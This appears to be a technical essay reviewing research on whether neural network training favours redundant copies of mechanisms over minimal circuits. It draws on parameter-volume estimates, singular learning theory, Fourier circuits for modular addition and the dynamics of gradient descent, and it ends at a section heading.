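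The two kinds of description length can move in opposite directions during training. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) reports that training shortens the algorithmic description of the weights by creating repeated patterns in them. In the Pythia models, the estimated $\lambda$ rose during training. These results are compatible because an exact description of the weights must include every random initial value, even those with no effect on the output. The network's own code contains only the information needed to specify its behaviour, which is not much for an untrained network.

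### Measured volumes of trained networks

The coefficient $\lambda$ measures how fast the volume shrinks with the tolerance, but not how large it is. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume itself. They moved a trained network's weights in a random direction and searched for the distance at which the change in its output probabilities exceeded the tolerance. The $N$th power of that distance, averaged over many directions, gives the volume. They weighted the volume by the distribution of initial weights, because weights with no effect would otherwise make it infinite.

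Sampling directions at random badly underestimates the volume of a long, thin region, because almost all of them soon run into a steep side. Scherlis and Belrose used statistics that the training algorithm already collects to sample flatter directions more often, then corrected for the uneven sampling. Their estimates rose considerably, which they take as a sign of greater accuracy because the method is very unlikely to overestimate by much.

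For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, they estimate the probability of drawing an equivalent network at random as about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, so the network's code, as measured here, is longer than a plain list of the weights at the commonly used 32 bits each. The volume estimate may be much too small, or training may have moved the weights to values that are very unlikely under the initial distribution.

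Scherlis and Belrose also varied the tolerance. The volume of the Pythia model shrank roughly as $\varepsilon^{N/2}$, as if it had no degeneracy. That would mean a $\lambda$ of about 15 million, whereas Urdshals and colleagues estimated values in the hundreds for models in the same family. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their result differs from earlier estimates because they compared outputs with the trained network's instead of using the training loss, or because their weighting cuts off the flat directions.

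The sampling could also produce this result. In the example with loss $w_1^2$ and a free $w_2$, a random direction almost never runs exactly along the valley, so the loss rises quadratically with distance. Every measured distance then shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and its $N$th power like $\varepsilon^{N/2}$, whatever the true $\lambda$ is. A few thousand directions in 31 million dimensions would be very unlikely to reveal the degeneracy.

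Comparisons between networks are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers. The volume around the Pythia model shrank throughout training, which agrees with the rising $\lambda$. Scherlis and Belrose also trained image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, some with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. These "poisoned" classifiers still fitted the training images but did worse on new ones and ended with smaller volumes.

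This can be reconciled with Fan and colleagues' finding that networks trained on more data generalised better and lay in smaller regions, if the volume reflects how much a network has learned, useful or not. Learning correct labels for more images and learning wrong answers for a poisoned set both restrict the weights. Neither experiment compares two mechanisms for the same function, so neither shows whether copies increase the volume.

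*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* measures a different volume, that of all solutions with a given accuracy on new images, in networks whose weights are either 1 or −1. For one network trained on 30 handwritten digits, the most common test accuracy among solutions that fitted all of them was 28.5%, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally narrowed with more data in the other networks too. So, at least when data are scarce, a short description in the network's code is not enough to predict what training finds.

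A network also has no single volume. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) measures the volume of good solutions at a fixed distance from a trained network, and this volume depends on both the dataset and which trained network is the reference. A claim that one solution is more robust than another should therefore specify the tolerance or distance, the data, and the weighting of the parameter space.

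### When the agreement is built into the code

A stronger version of the reconciling claim is that simplicity is the same thing as robustness to changes in the parameters, because a simple solution leaves many parameters free. The researcher Zach Furman agrees, for reasons from singular learning theory, that the map from parameters to functions strongly favours simple functions, but he warns that the claim can easily become a tautology.

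The warning applies to the two-part code. Urdshals and colleagues deliberately assign short codewords to solutions that fill a large volume, so the claim that robust solutions have short codewords cannot be false. It becomes empirical only if simplicity is measured independently of volume. Mingard and colleagues did this for functions by measuring how well a list of outputs compresses. For mechanisms, the independent measure could be a count of working parts, which can disagree with the volume, as the backup pair shows.

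*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* makes a similar criticism of volume as a basic explanation of generalisation. It calls this explanation "either tautological or ill-defined" because whether a solution generalises depends on data outside the training set, and it treats the preference for simple functions as more fundamental.

A result about prequential codes has the same limitation. In a prequential code, the sender and receiver train identical networks as the data arrive, and the sender encodes each new example using the predictions of the network trained so far. The receiver ends up with the trained network without being sent any weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the excess length of such a code is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters, relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm produces. If the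 algorithm often produces networks with copies, those networks have short descriptions relative to that distribution, so the short descriptions can't explain why the algorithm produces copies.

### Robustness to what?

Parameter volume measures how much a network's weights can change while its outputs on a given set of inputs stay nearly the same. A network that is more robust in this sense also has a shorter description, provided that the network itself defines the code. Backup heads suggest a different kind of robustness, to the removal of a part.

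In the shared job, every split between the two parts occupies the same volume and so has the same code length, but ablation can distinguish the splits. If the split is $(1, 0)$, removing the second part changes nothing and removing the first destroys the output. If the split is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, removing either part halves the output.

Urdshals and colleagues also removed random attention heads from Pythia models and retrained the rest for 1,000 steps. The resulting losses were so irregular that the researchers did not compare them with $\lambda$. Retraining would have complicated the comparison anyway, because it gives the remaining heads time to learn what the removed heads did.

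*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) builds tolerance to ablation into its definition of a mechanism. The method splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Removing the other pieces in any combination, even the most harmful one an adversary can find, should not change the output on that input. The list of pieces used on each input can be short even if the weights inside each piece must be very precise. In that case, the network's volume is small and its code length is large.

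Copies help against noise in the activations, but neither the curvature nor $\lambda$ reflects this benefit. In the fully connected linear network of depth 3, one working chain and eight units sharing a signal had the same trace, sum of squared weights and $\lambda$. Suppose that each unit in the last hidden layer distorts its own signal by an independent random error of 10%. The output of the single chain is then off by 10%, while the errors of the eight units partly cancel and leave about 3.5%.

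Some changes to the input are equivalent to changes to the weights. A weight in the first layer multiplies an input, so raising the weight by 1% has the same effect on their product as raising the input by 1%. A network that tolerates small changes to its first-layer weights therefore tolerates some small changes to its training inputs. It may still fail on a new kind of input, such as a sentence in which the first name is no longer the right answer.

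## Modular addition: one frequency, a few or all of them

We need a task with a known small circuit to test whether training finds the smallest one. Modular addition is the best-studied example. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. For $p = 113$, the answer to 100 + 50 is 37.

### How the Fourier algorithm works

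Networks trained on this task usually place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number $a$ gets the angle $2\pi ka/p$, where the whole number $k$, called the frequency, says how many turns the angle makes as $a$ counts from 0 to $p$. The network adds the angles for $a$ and $b$, and passing a full turn takes away $p$ automatically. It then compares the sum with the angle for each possible answer $c$ and gives $c$ the score

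$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k A_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p},$$

where $A_k$ is the amplitude of frequency $k$.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. If $p$ is prime, it reaches 1 nowhere else, because $k(a+b-c)$ is a multiple of $p$ only when $a+b-c$ is. A single nonzero frequency is therefore enough to rank the right answer first for every pair of inputs, and any further frequency is redundant for this ranking. Since $k$ and $p-k$ give the same cosine, there are 56 different nonzero frequencies for $p = 113$.

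If the modulus is not prime, some frequencies are not enough on their own to determine the answer. With a modulus of 66, frequency 11 gives the same score to answers that differ by 6, so the network needs another frequency to tell them apart.

A neuron can multiply two waves by squaring their sum, because $(u+v)^2$ contains $2uv$. The product of two cosines contains the cosine of the sum of their angles, which the network must compute, and neurons with shifted waves can cancel the other terms. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network that does this with $4(p-1)$ neurons for all frequencies, or eight per frequency. For $p = 113$, this construction uses eight neurons for one frequency and 448 for all 56.

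A ReLU network can solve the task with even fewer neurons and no circle. One neuron holds $s = a+b$. Two others hold $\max(0, s-p+1)$ and $\max(0, s-p)$, whose difference is 1 once $s$ reaches $p$ and 0 before that. A fourth neuron always outputs 1. The output layer can then compute the remainder $r$ and give each answer $c$ the score $2cr - c^2$, which is highest at $c = r$. However, some of the output weights exceed 25,000 for $p = 113$, and the right answer's score is only 1 above the next highest.

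### What an extra frequency buys

The margin is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. Suppose that the amplitudes are positive and add up to 1, and that $p = 113$. With one frequency, some wrong answer is only one step of $2\pi/113$ away from the right one on the circle, so the margin is

$$1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{113} \approx 0.0015.$$

With all 56 frequencies at equal amplitude, the cosines for any wrong answer sum to $-\tfrac12$, so every wrong answer scores $-\tfrac{1}{112}$ and the margin is $\tfrac{113}{112}$, or about 1.009. No other choice of amplitudes gives a larger margin. Each cosine sums to zero over the 113 possible answers, so the 112 wrong scores always average $-\tfrac{1}{112}$, and the highest of them cannot be below the average.

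Five frequencies already achieve almost half of this margin. With frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the strongest wrong answer is 16 away from the right one, and its cosines are 0.99, 0.96, 0.34, 0.94 and −0.65. Only 41 and 52 clearly separate it from the right answer. The five cosines average 0.52, which leaves a margin of 0.48.

The choice of frequencies also matters. Frequencies 1 and 2 make a poor pair because wrong answers next to the right one score highly on both. The table also shows the loss, again the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability.

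| Frequencies | Margin | Loss at total amplitude 20 | Total amplitude for a loss of 0.0000002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 2.3 | 10,450 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.0039 | 1.9 | 4,180 |
| 1 and 15 | 0.086 | 0.63 | 196 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 0.48 | 0.0003 | 34 |
| All 56 | 1.009 | 0.0000002 | 20 |

All five networks compute every sum correctly, but at the same total amplitude their losses differ by a factor of ten million. The first few extra frequencies provide most of the benefit. At equal loss, going from one frequency to five reduces the total amplitude needed by more than 10,000 units, while going from five to 56 reduces it by only 14 more.

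### When the best network uses every frequency

Morwani and colleagues prove a version of this result for whole networks. They consider networks with one hidden layer of at least $4(p-1)$ neurons that square their input. If such a network has the largest possible margin for the size of its weights, each neuron has a single frequency, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extend the theorem to sums of more than two numbers. They also trained a network to add four numbers modulo 47, and its neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies.

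An older theorem links the largest possible margin to training. If the loss includes a very small penalty on the size of the weights, the network with the lowest total loss comes close to that margin, and it gets closer as the penalty shrinks. Gradient descent might not find this network, but in the paper's experiments the trained networks approached the predicted margin and used all the frequencies.

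The proof also depends on how one measures size. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies its output by eight, and Morwani and colleagues chose a measure that adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, so a fixed size means a fixed total amplitude, as in the table. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares, which also limits the total amplitude in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because doubling a neuron's weights there multiplies its output by four. With more layers of weights, spreading the same amplitude increases the weight decay penalty, as it did for the parallel chains.

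We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose that each frequency has its own weights in each of $L$ layers and that the sum of squared weights is fixed. Splitting the job equally among $m$ frequencies then multiplies the total amplitude by $m^{1-L/2}$, which gives these margins:

| Layers of weights | One frequency | Five frequencies | All 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.48 | 1.009 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
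| 4 | 0.0015 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With two layers, the full set is best. With three or four, five frequencies beat both one and 56.

### How many frequencies trained networks use

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found a similar change in trained networks. In networks with one hidden layer and a separate input unit for each number, the neurons covered all the available frequencies. Networks with a second hidden layer, or with a first layer that learns a list of features for each number, used far fewer. Earlier experiments with such learned features had found between three and seven frequencies. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why the change occurs. The estimate above may explain it, since both additions bring another layer of weights, but nobody seems to have tested this.

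They also explain why a few frequencies are enough. Suppose that $m$ frequencies are drawn at random with equal amplitude and that $n$ is the modulus. By their calculation, the margin exceeds a share $\delta$ of the right answer's score, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For a 50% chance of a margin above about 0.16, this simplifies to $m > \ln n$, or at least five frequencies for a modulus of 113 and nine for 4,999. The derivation replaces cosines with parabolas, which approximate them poorly far from the peak, so the formula is more reliable for the growth rate than for the exact threshold.

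To check the growth rate, McCracken and colleagues trained networks with learned features on moduli from 3 to 4,999 and counted the frequencies. The counts closely followed a logarithmic curve. But as the modulus grew, they also lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the weight decay from 0.005 to 0.0000005, so the curve may partly reflect these changes.

Some of their other results bear directly on copies:

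- Networks with a single frequency did occur, but rarely, and only at the edge of the range of training settings. Gradient descent can therefore reach a one-frequency solution but usually doesn't.
- Wider networks used somewhat fewer frequencies. This is the opposite of what Doimo and colleagues saw in image classifiers, where extra width produced more clones.
- Over 100,000 random starts with a modulus of 91, networks that used frequency 2 were less likely to use frequencies 1 and 4. These are poor partners for the same reason as 1 and 2 in the table, so the choice of copies seems to respond to the margin.
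- Deeper networks used fewer frequencies but had lower losses and larger margins. Their later layers repeated some of the first layer's computation, which McCracken and colleagues interpret as error correction.

The last result shows that counting frequencies can miss repeated work, because a deep network may use fewer frequencies and still do the same computation more than once. Calling this repetition "error correction" doesn't settle what causes it, because McCracken and colleagues explain its benefit by a higher score for the right answer, which lowers the loss.

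### Neurons that vote

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, looked more closely at how the neurons combine. They trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons on all pairs of numbers modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared. Within each frequency, the starting points of the waves, called phases, were spread evenly around the circle.

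The result has been described as majority voting. Each neuron's output contains a signal that peaks at the right answer and noise that depends on the neuron's phase. Adding the outputs of neurons with the same frequency and evenly spread phases cancels this noise. A single frequency therefore needs several neurons with different phases to work properly, so these neurons are not all copies of one another.

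Different frequencies also cover for each other. In the version of the network that He and colleagues analyse, which squares its inputs, the strength of a frequency's signal depends on the difference between the two numbers:

$$\cos^2\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}.$$

For $p = 113$, this falls to about 0.0002 for the worst pairs. The right answer still scores highest, but only barely. Another frequency has different worst pairs, so a network that uses both has fewer pairs with such a small lead. Even with every frequency, this network's output also has peaks at the wrong answers $2a$ and $2b$ (mod $p$), half as high as the peak at the right answer.

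To measure the benefit, He and colleagues built networks by hand with 128 neurons and a fixed scale for every neuron's weights. They varied only the number of frequencies and averaged the loss over the possible choices of frequencies.

| Number of frequencies | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 0.00000003 |
| All | 0.000000000000007 |

Restricting the phases also raised the loss. With all frequencies but phases from only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from guessing uniformly among 23 answers.

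This experiment confirms the margin calculation in an actual network with a fixed budget. It doesn't show what would happen if the networks with fewer frequencies could use larger weights, which would also lower their loss.

### Copies from the random start

A wide network might also cover many frequencies by chance. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. Early in training, these frequencies grow at different speeds, and the one with the most favorable starting values comes to dominate the neuron.

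In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a suitable random initialization, every frequency is equally likely to become dominant in a given neuron. In their analysis, the neurons first settle on their frequencies, and the network then increases its margin by scaling them up. Most of the spread of frequencies across neurons therefore arises before the second stage, where it is most clearly beneficial.

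A wide network can end up with almost every frequency by chance, even if nothing in training favours variety. If each of 448 neurons is independently assigned one of 56 frequencies at random, only about 0.02 frequencies remain unused on average. With 128 neurons, about 5.6 do. Each neuron still grows because its growth lowers the loss.

Weight decay then removes some neurons. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, found that most neurons in their networks shrank towards zero, while the few that grew each had nearly a single frequency. In their analysis, a neuron survives if its own starting weights let it grow quickly enough. Weight decay therefore removes slow-growing neurons whether or not they duplicate another neuron's frequency.

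However, chance cannot fully explain which frequencies a network uses or how many. If each frequency appeared independently of the others, frequencies 1 and 4 would not be rarer in networks that already use frequency 2, and a wide network would not end up with only a handful of frequencies.

### The same training loss with more neurons

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) come closest to a comparison at equal loss. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31 and changed only the learning rule. The standard rule was Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The modified rule rescaled the gradient of every neuron in the first hidden layer to the same length, without changing its direction, before applying Adam.

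They measured how widely the computation was spread by an effective number of neurons. If $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights, this number is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The measure equals 256 if all the neurons have outgoing weights of equal size and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. With the standard rule it was about 154, and about 84 neurons had almost no outgoing weight. With equal gradients it was about 254. Both networks used the same Fourier algorithm, and their training loss, margin and total weight size differed by at most a few per cent.

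The number of working neurons in these networks therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the task and the loss. Sager and colleagues trace the difference to weight decay. In their standard setup, Adam adds the decay to each neuron's gradient. If a neuron receives a small gradient, the decay outweighs it and the neuron's weights shrink towards zero. Reducing the decay for such neurons, without changing their gradients, had the same effect as equalising the gradients.

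The modified rule also raised the effective share of the neurons in a network that had already learned the task, from 60% to more than 95% within 300 epochs (passes through the training data). The network's accuracy on new pairs stayed above 98% during this period.

The extra neurons made the network more robust. When the researchers always removed the neuron that mattered most, accuracy fell below one half after 23 neurons in the standard network and after 61 in the evenly spread one. Removing the least useful neurons first gave a different picture:

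| | Standard rule | Equal gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons that could go before accuracy fell below 90% | 191 | 160 |

The standard network is the more concentrated of the two, but 65 of its 256 neurons were enough for 90% accuracy. Weight decay reduced the share of neurons in use from almost all, when the network first fitted its training set, to around 60% by the time it generalised. The reduction stopped far short of a minimal circuit.

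These results have two limitations as a test for copies. The networks differed slightly on new pairs, so they didn't compute exactly the same function. Sager and colleagues also counted neurons rather than frequencies, and two neurons with the same frequency may be copies or parts of one mechanism that cancel each other's noise.

### Who pays for the copies?

Together, these studies refute the claim that training finds the smallest circuit that gives the right answers. One frequency would be enough, but trained networks typically use several or all of them. The gap between trained networks and the smallest sufficient circuit is even larger when the four-neuron ReLU circuit is considered.

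A defender of the minimal-circuit prior can reply that the claim was about solutions that fit equally well, and solutions with different numbers of frequencies don't. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even after every answer is right. If something also limits the size of the weights, adding a frequency can lower the loss with a much smaller increase in weight size than strengthening the existing one. The network then learns the extra frequencies because they directly lower the loss, like the second ordinary head in the name-copying example, so they aren't evidence about a preference among equally good solutions.

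I think this reply is right about the number of frequencies. Morwani and colleagues' theorem assumes this combination of loss and size limit, and McCracken and colleagues' networks avoid the pairs of frequencies that add little margin. But the reply also means that the minimal-circuit prior predicts very little about networks trained in the usual way, since the usual loss always rewards a larger margin. One could avoid this by redefining the prior to favor the smallest circuit that reaches a given loss with weights of a given size, but in this task that circuit may well contain many frequencies.

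Unlike the two heads, which one strong head could replace exactly, two frequencies produce scores that no single frequency can reproduce, however large its amplitude. Networks with different sets of frequencies give the same answers but different probabilities, so they compute different functions. Comparing them therefore cannot show which mechanism training is more likely to produce for the same function.

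### What a comparison at equal loss would need

One could start with networks that have one, five and 56 frequencies and scale each to the same loss, as in the last column of the first table. The ordinary loss would keep rewarding a larger margin, so the experiment needs a loss that stops falling once the margin is large enough. It also needs runs without weight decay, because networks with equal losses cannot also have equal weights. The network with one frequency needs about 520 times the amplitude of the one with all 56. If frequencies still appeared or disappeared, the usual reward for margin could not be the reason.

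Researchers would have to compare the number of frequencies in networks trained from random starts with the number expected if each neuron's frequency were independent of the others. Otherwise, they could mistake frequencies covered by chance for evidence that training favors covering them.

A stricter test would fix the function by training the network to output particular scores, for example those of frequency 1 with an amplitude of 20. Any deviation in either direction would be penalized, so extra margin would count as an error. Eight squaring neurons can produce these scores exactly, and so can 16 or 80 if each contributes less. Researchers could vary the width, the weight decay and the learning rule and count the neurons that remain active. The minimal-circuit prior predicts a number near the smallest that works, at any width. If the number grew with the width at the same loss, and the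 extra neurons could take over when others were removed, training would be keeping active copies that don't lower the loss.

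## Whether gradient descent favours copies

The volume calculations describe a learner that draws parameters at random and keeps those that fit the data. Gradient descent starts at one point and moves downhill, so it can reach only the solutions that a downhill path from that point leads to. A network with copies might belong to a large region of parameter space that training rarely reaches, or to a tiny one that it reaches often.

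### Do trained networks resemble random draws?

The best-known comparison is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020). They trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts on tasks such as sorting images or film reviews into two classes. They usually stopped training a network as soon as it made no errors on the training set, then recorded its labels for a set of test inputs. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they also estimated how often randomly drawn networks that fit the training set would produce the same labels. The two frequencies agreed well for SGD and several of its variants, even though the estimated probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Smaller differences remained and depended on settings such as the batch size.

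A function in this experiment is a list of test labels, so the agreement covers only the total $P(f)$, not how that probability is divided among mechanisms. Training also stops at the first perfect fit, which excludes most later changes, including the growth in margin that favoured extra frequencies in modular addition.

Later work found larger differences, even between functions. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared SGD with random draws on two-class tasks with very few training examples. Widening the network improved SGD's accuracy on new data but hardly changed the accuracy of random draws. They attribute SGD's advantage to larger margins. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, width did help random draws a little. With 600 handwritten digits, doubling the hidden layer raised the most common accuracy of random draws by 2.1 percentage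 points, compared with 0.5 points for gradient descent.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that gradient descent and guess and check can differ completely. They use a product of weight matrices to reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple (low-rank) structure from a limited set of measurements. As the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the measurements. Each entry of the product in a very wide random network is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries become nearly independent and the measured ones carry almost no information about the rest. Guess and check improves with depth, because a long product of random matrices is close to the simplest possible structure. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth they tried.

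### Where the path stops

The backup pair from the volume calculations shows that gradient descent can treat a copy differently than random sampling does. Its two parts have errors $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the loss is $(w_1w_2)^2$. The slopes are $2w_1w_2^2$ and $2w_1^2w_2$, so gradient descent with very small steps leaves $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ unchanged. If training starts at $(0.9, 0.5)$, it ends at about $(0.75, 0)$. The better part becomes perfect, but the worse part improves only a little because its slope shrinks to zero as the better part's error does.

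Both parts had an error below 0.1 in 42% of the solutions found by random sampling at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, but in only about 3.5% of gradient descent runs from a uniformly random start. The loss landscape is the same in both cases. Random sampling favours the corner where both parts work because the low-loss region is widest there, while gradient descent stops at the first point it reaches on the valley floor.

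The same thing happens wherever a network is degenerate. The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's output, so a parameter with no effect on the output has zero gradient, and one with almost no effect has a gradient close to zero. Training can therefore get stuck near degenerate points. This preserves any surplus already there, such as a working copy, a half-built one or a part that doesn't affect the output, but it doesn't build new copies.

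Noise could free a network that is stuck. Langevin sampling adds random noise to every downhill step, and after enough time the parameters visit each region in proportion to its probability under the Bayesian posterior. SGD is also noisy because its batches are random. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like Langevin sampling if this noise were equally strong everywhere and in all directions. Cullen and colleagues state a similar result for small steps and small batches. The strength of the noise, or temperature, is then proportional to $\eta/(nB)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $n$ the number of examples and $B$ the batch size.

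*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that training for a very long time and then reducing the noise to zero can give a different result from removing the noise first, because noiseless training can stay in a local minimum forever.

Real gradient noise also varies across parameter space. If a network fits every example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero, so both the slope and the noise are zero. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find the same pattern in networks of purely linear layers. For each feature, SGD settles into the same distribution as training without gradient noise, unless the labels are noisy. With noisy labels, it approximates a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as the loss rises.

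Direct evidence that free energy governs ordinary training is also weak. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53 and tested whether the change in free energy predicted how long the transition from memorising to generalising took. Among the 168 networks that made this transition, the relationship was in the expected direction but explained little of the variation. In a second kind of toy network, even the direction depended on the method used to detect transitions.

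### Noise that makes neurons identical

Two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients from every batch, so SGD can never separate them. A neuron whose weights are all zero also stays that way if its activation function returns zero for an input of zero. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) define an invariant set as a set of parameter values that SGD cannot leave once it enters, and show that gradient noise can pull a network towards such sets.

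Suppose two neurons differ by a small amount $\theta$. The slope and the noise are then roughly proportional to $\theta$, so each training step multiplies $\theta$ by a random factor. Let this factor be 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. On average, $\theta$ grows by 5% per step. But one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so after 50 of each it has fallen to about half a per cent of its original size. A few runs with enormous growth raise the average, while in a typical run the neurons become identical.

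If $L''$ is the curvature of the loss at $\theta = 0$ and $D$ measures the strength of the noise, the neurons attract each other when

$$L''(0) + \tfrac12 D''(0) > 0.$$

Strong noise can satisfy this condition, and so create copies, even when $L''(0)$ is negative, meaning that separating the neurons would lower the training loss. Noise of constant strength, as in Langevin sampling, would keep pushing the neurons apart, so the Bayesian calculations do not include this effect.

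Chen and colleagues looked for such collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, several layers contained large groups of neurons with almost identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. Batch size had complicated effects, although smaller batches should also leave fewer independent neurons because they make the noise stronger. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that collapse uses up some of the extra width.

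One of their experiments comes close to comparing networks at equal loss. At a high learning rate, the training loss and test accuracy levelled off after 10,000 steps, but the number of independent neurons continued to fall. The longer they waited before lowering the learning rate, the more accurate the final network was.

Ten identical neurons compute the same thing as one neuron with ten times the outgoing weight. The group is ten times as large as necessary if every neuron counts, but as simple as one neuron if only distinct neurons count. This result is therefore consistent with both a preference for redundancy and a preference for simplicity. However, the copies are not backups, because their outputs add up. Removing one of the ten takes away a tenth of their joint output, and the other nine don't make up for it.

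Label noise can also complete a backup. Earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite proves that noisy labels make gradient descent drift along a valley floor towards a lower trace of the Hessian. In the backup pair, the trace is $2w_2^2$ when the first part is perfect, so this drift would reduce $w_2$ until the second part is perfect too. In networks where copies raise the trace, the same drift would disfavour them.

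### Growing from small weights

Networks that start with very small weights often learn in steps, with long plateaus in the loss between sudden drops. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain these steps by the number of units needed to compute the network's current function, where a unit can be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head. During each plateau, the network computes a function that a narrower network could compute. The next drop usually increases the number of units needed by one or a few.

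Many units can be active even when learning is stepwise. If a unit's size $v$ grows at a rate proportional to $v$, as in a two-layer linear network, two units that start at 0.010 and 0.009 keep the same ratio, and the second has reached 0.9 when the first reaches 1. If the rate is proportional to $v^2$, the second has reached only 0.083 by then. Zhang, Saxe and Latham find that in linear networks all the units turn towards the same feature and share it. In networks with squaring neurons and in a simplified kind of attention, they find that one unit grows while the others stay near zero. Stepwise learning can therefore produce many copies of a feature or only one, even though the function gains complexity at the same gradual pace.

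For attention heads, this predicts that one head learns a feature before the others have grown much. Adding heads makes the largest starting values more similar, which shortens the pauses between learning steps and should let several heads grow at nearly the same time. The evidence comes mainly from small networks with simplified attention. Large random starting weights usually prevent these steps.

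In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) explain how the growth of one neuron affects those that are still small. Each small neuron grows according to how well its output matches the network's remaining error. When one neuron becomes large, the active neurons adjust until they have reduced the error as far as they can, and the small neurons then respond only to the error that is left. In modular addition, this process adds frequencies in order of their strength in the encoding of the input numbers. Under squared error, a feature that the network has fitted perfectly contributes nothing to the remaining error, so training does not push later neurons to copy it.

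With the usual loss for language models, some error always remains that a second name-copying head can reduce. We should therefore expect stepwise learning to prevent copies more effectively under squared error. Corlouer and colleagues find that gradient noise doesn't fundamentally change stepwise learning in linear networks.

### One neuron or eight for the same function

The clearest comparison of mechanisms for the same function is by Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*. The network has to imitate a single ReLU neuron. Its own eight neurons start with identical outputs, each with a strength of ⅛ and pointing in the same slightly wrong direction. Only the balance between their incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $a$ differs:

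$$\delta = a^2 - \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

Different balances can give the same output, as in the rescaling objection to flatness, so all versions of the network begin by computing the same function.

If all eight neurons have the same $\delta$, they receive matching updates, turn together towards the correct direction and end with a strength of ⅛ each. Wang then sets $\delta$ to 32 for one neuron and −32 for the other seven. The first neuron now has a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights, so it turns quickly and reaches the correct direction while the others have barely moved. As it fits the target, the error shrinks and the others almost stop turning. Their outputs would now only add errors, so their strengths fall to zero. Their incoming weights keep a length of about 5.7, but their outgoing weights vanish, so they no longer contribute to the network's output.

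Both networks end with the same function and zero loss, but one has eight active copies and the other has none. The difference can't be explained by the final loss, the final function or the initial function. Wang proves the result for sufficiently large imbalances and a starting direction within 60 degrees of the correct one. Exact duplicates are rare in practice, but the effect also appeared with eight different starting directions and two features to learn. When the two favoured neurons started near different features, they learned both features in all 20 runs. When they started near the same feature, other neurons sometimes kept part of the second feature.

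Weight decay gradually reduces the imbalance, so it can weaken the favoured neuron's advantage before that neuron has finished learning. With two layers, every split has the same minimum sum of squared weights, so weight decay doesn't directly favour either final arrangement.

### Dropout pays for copies

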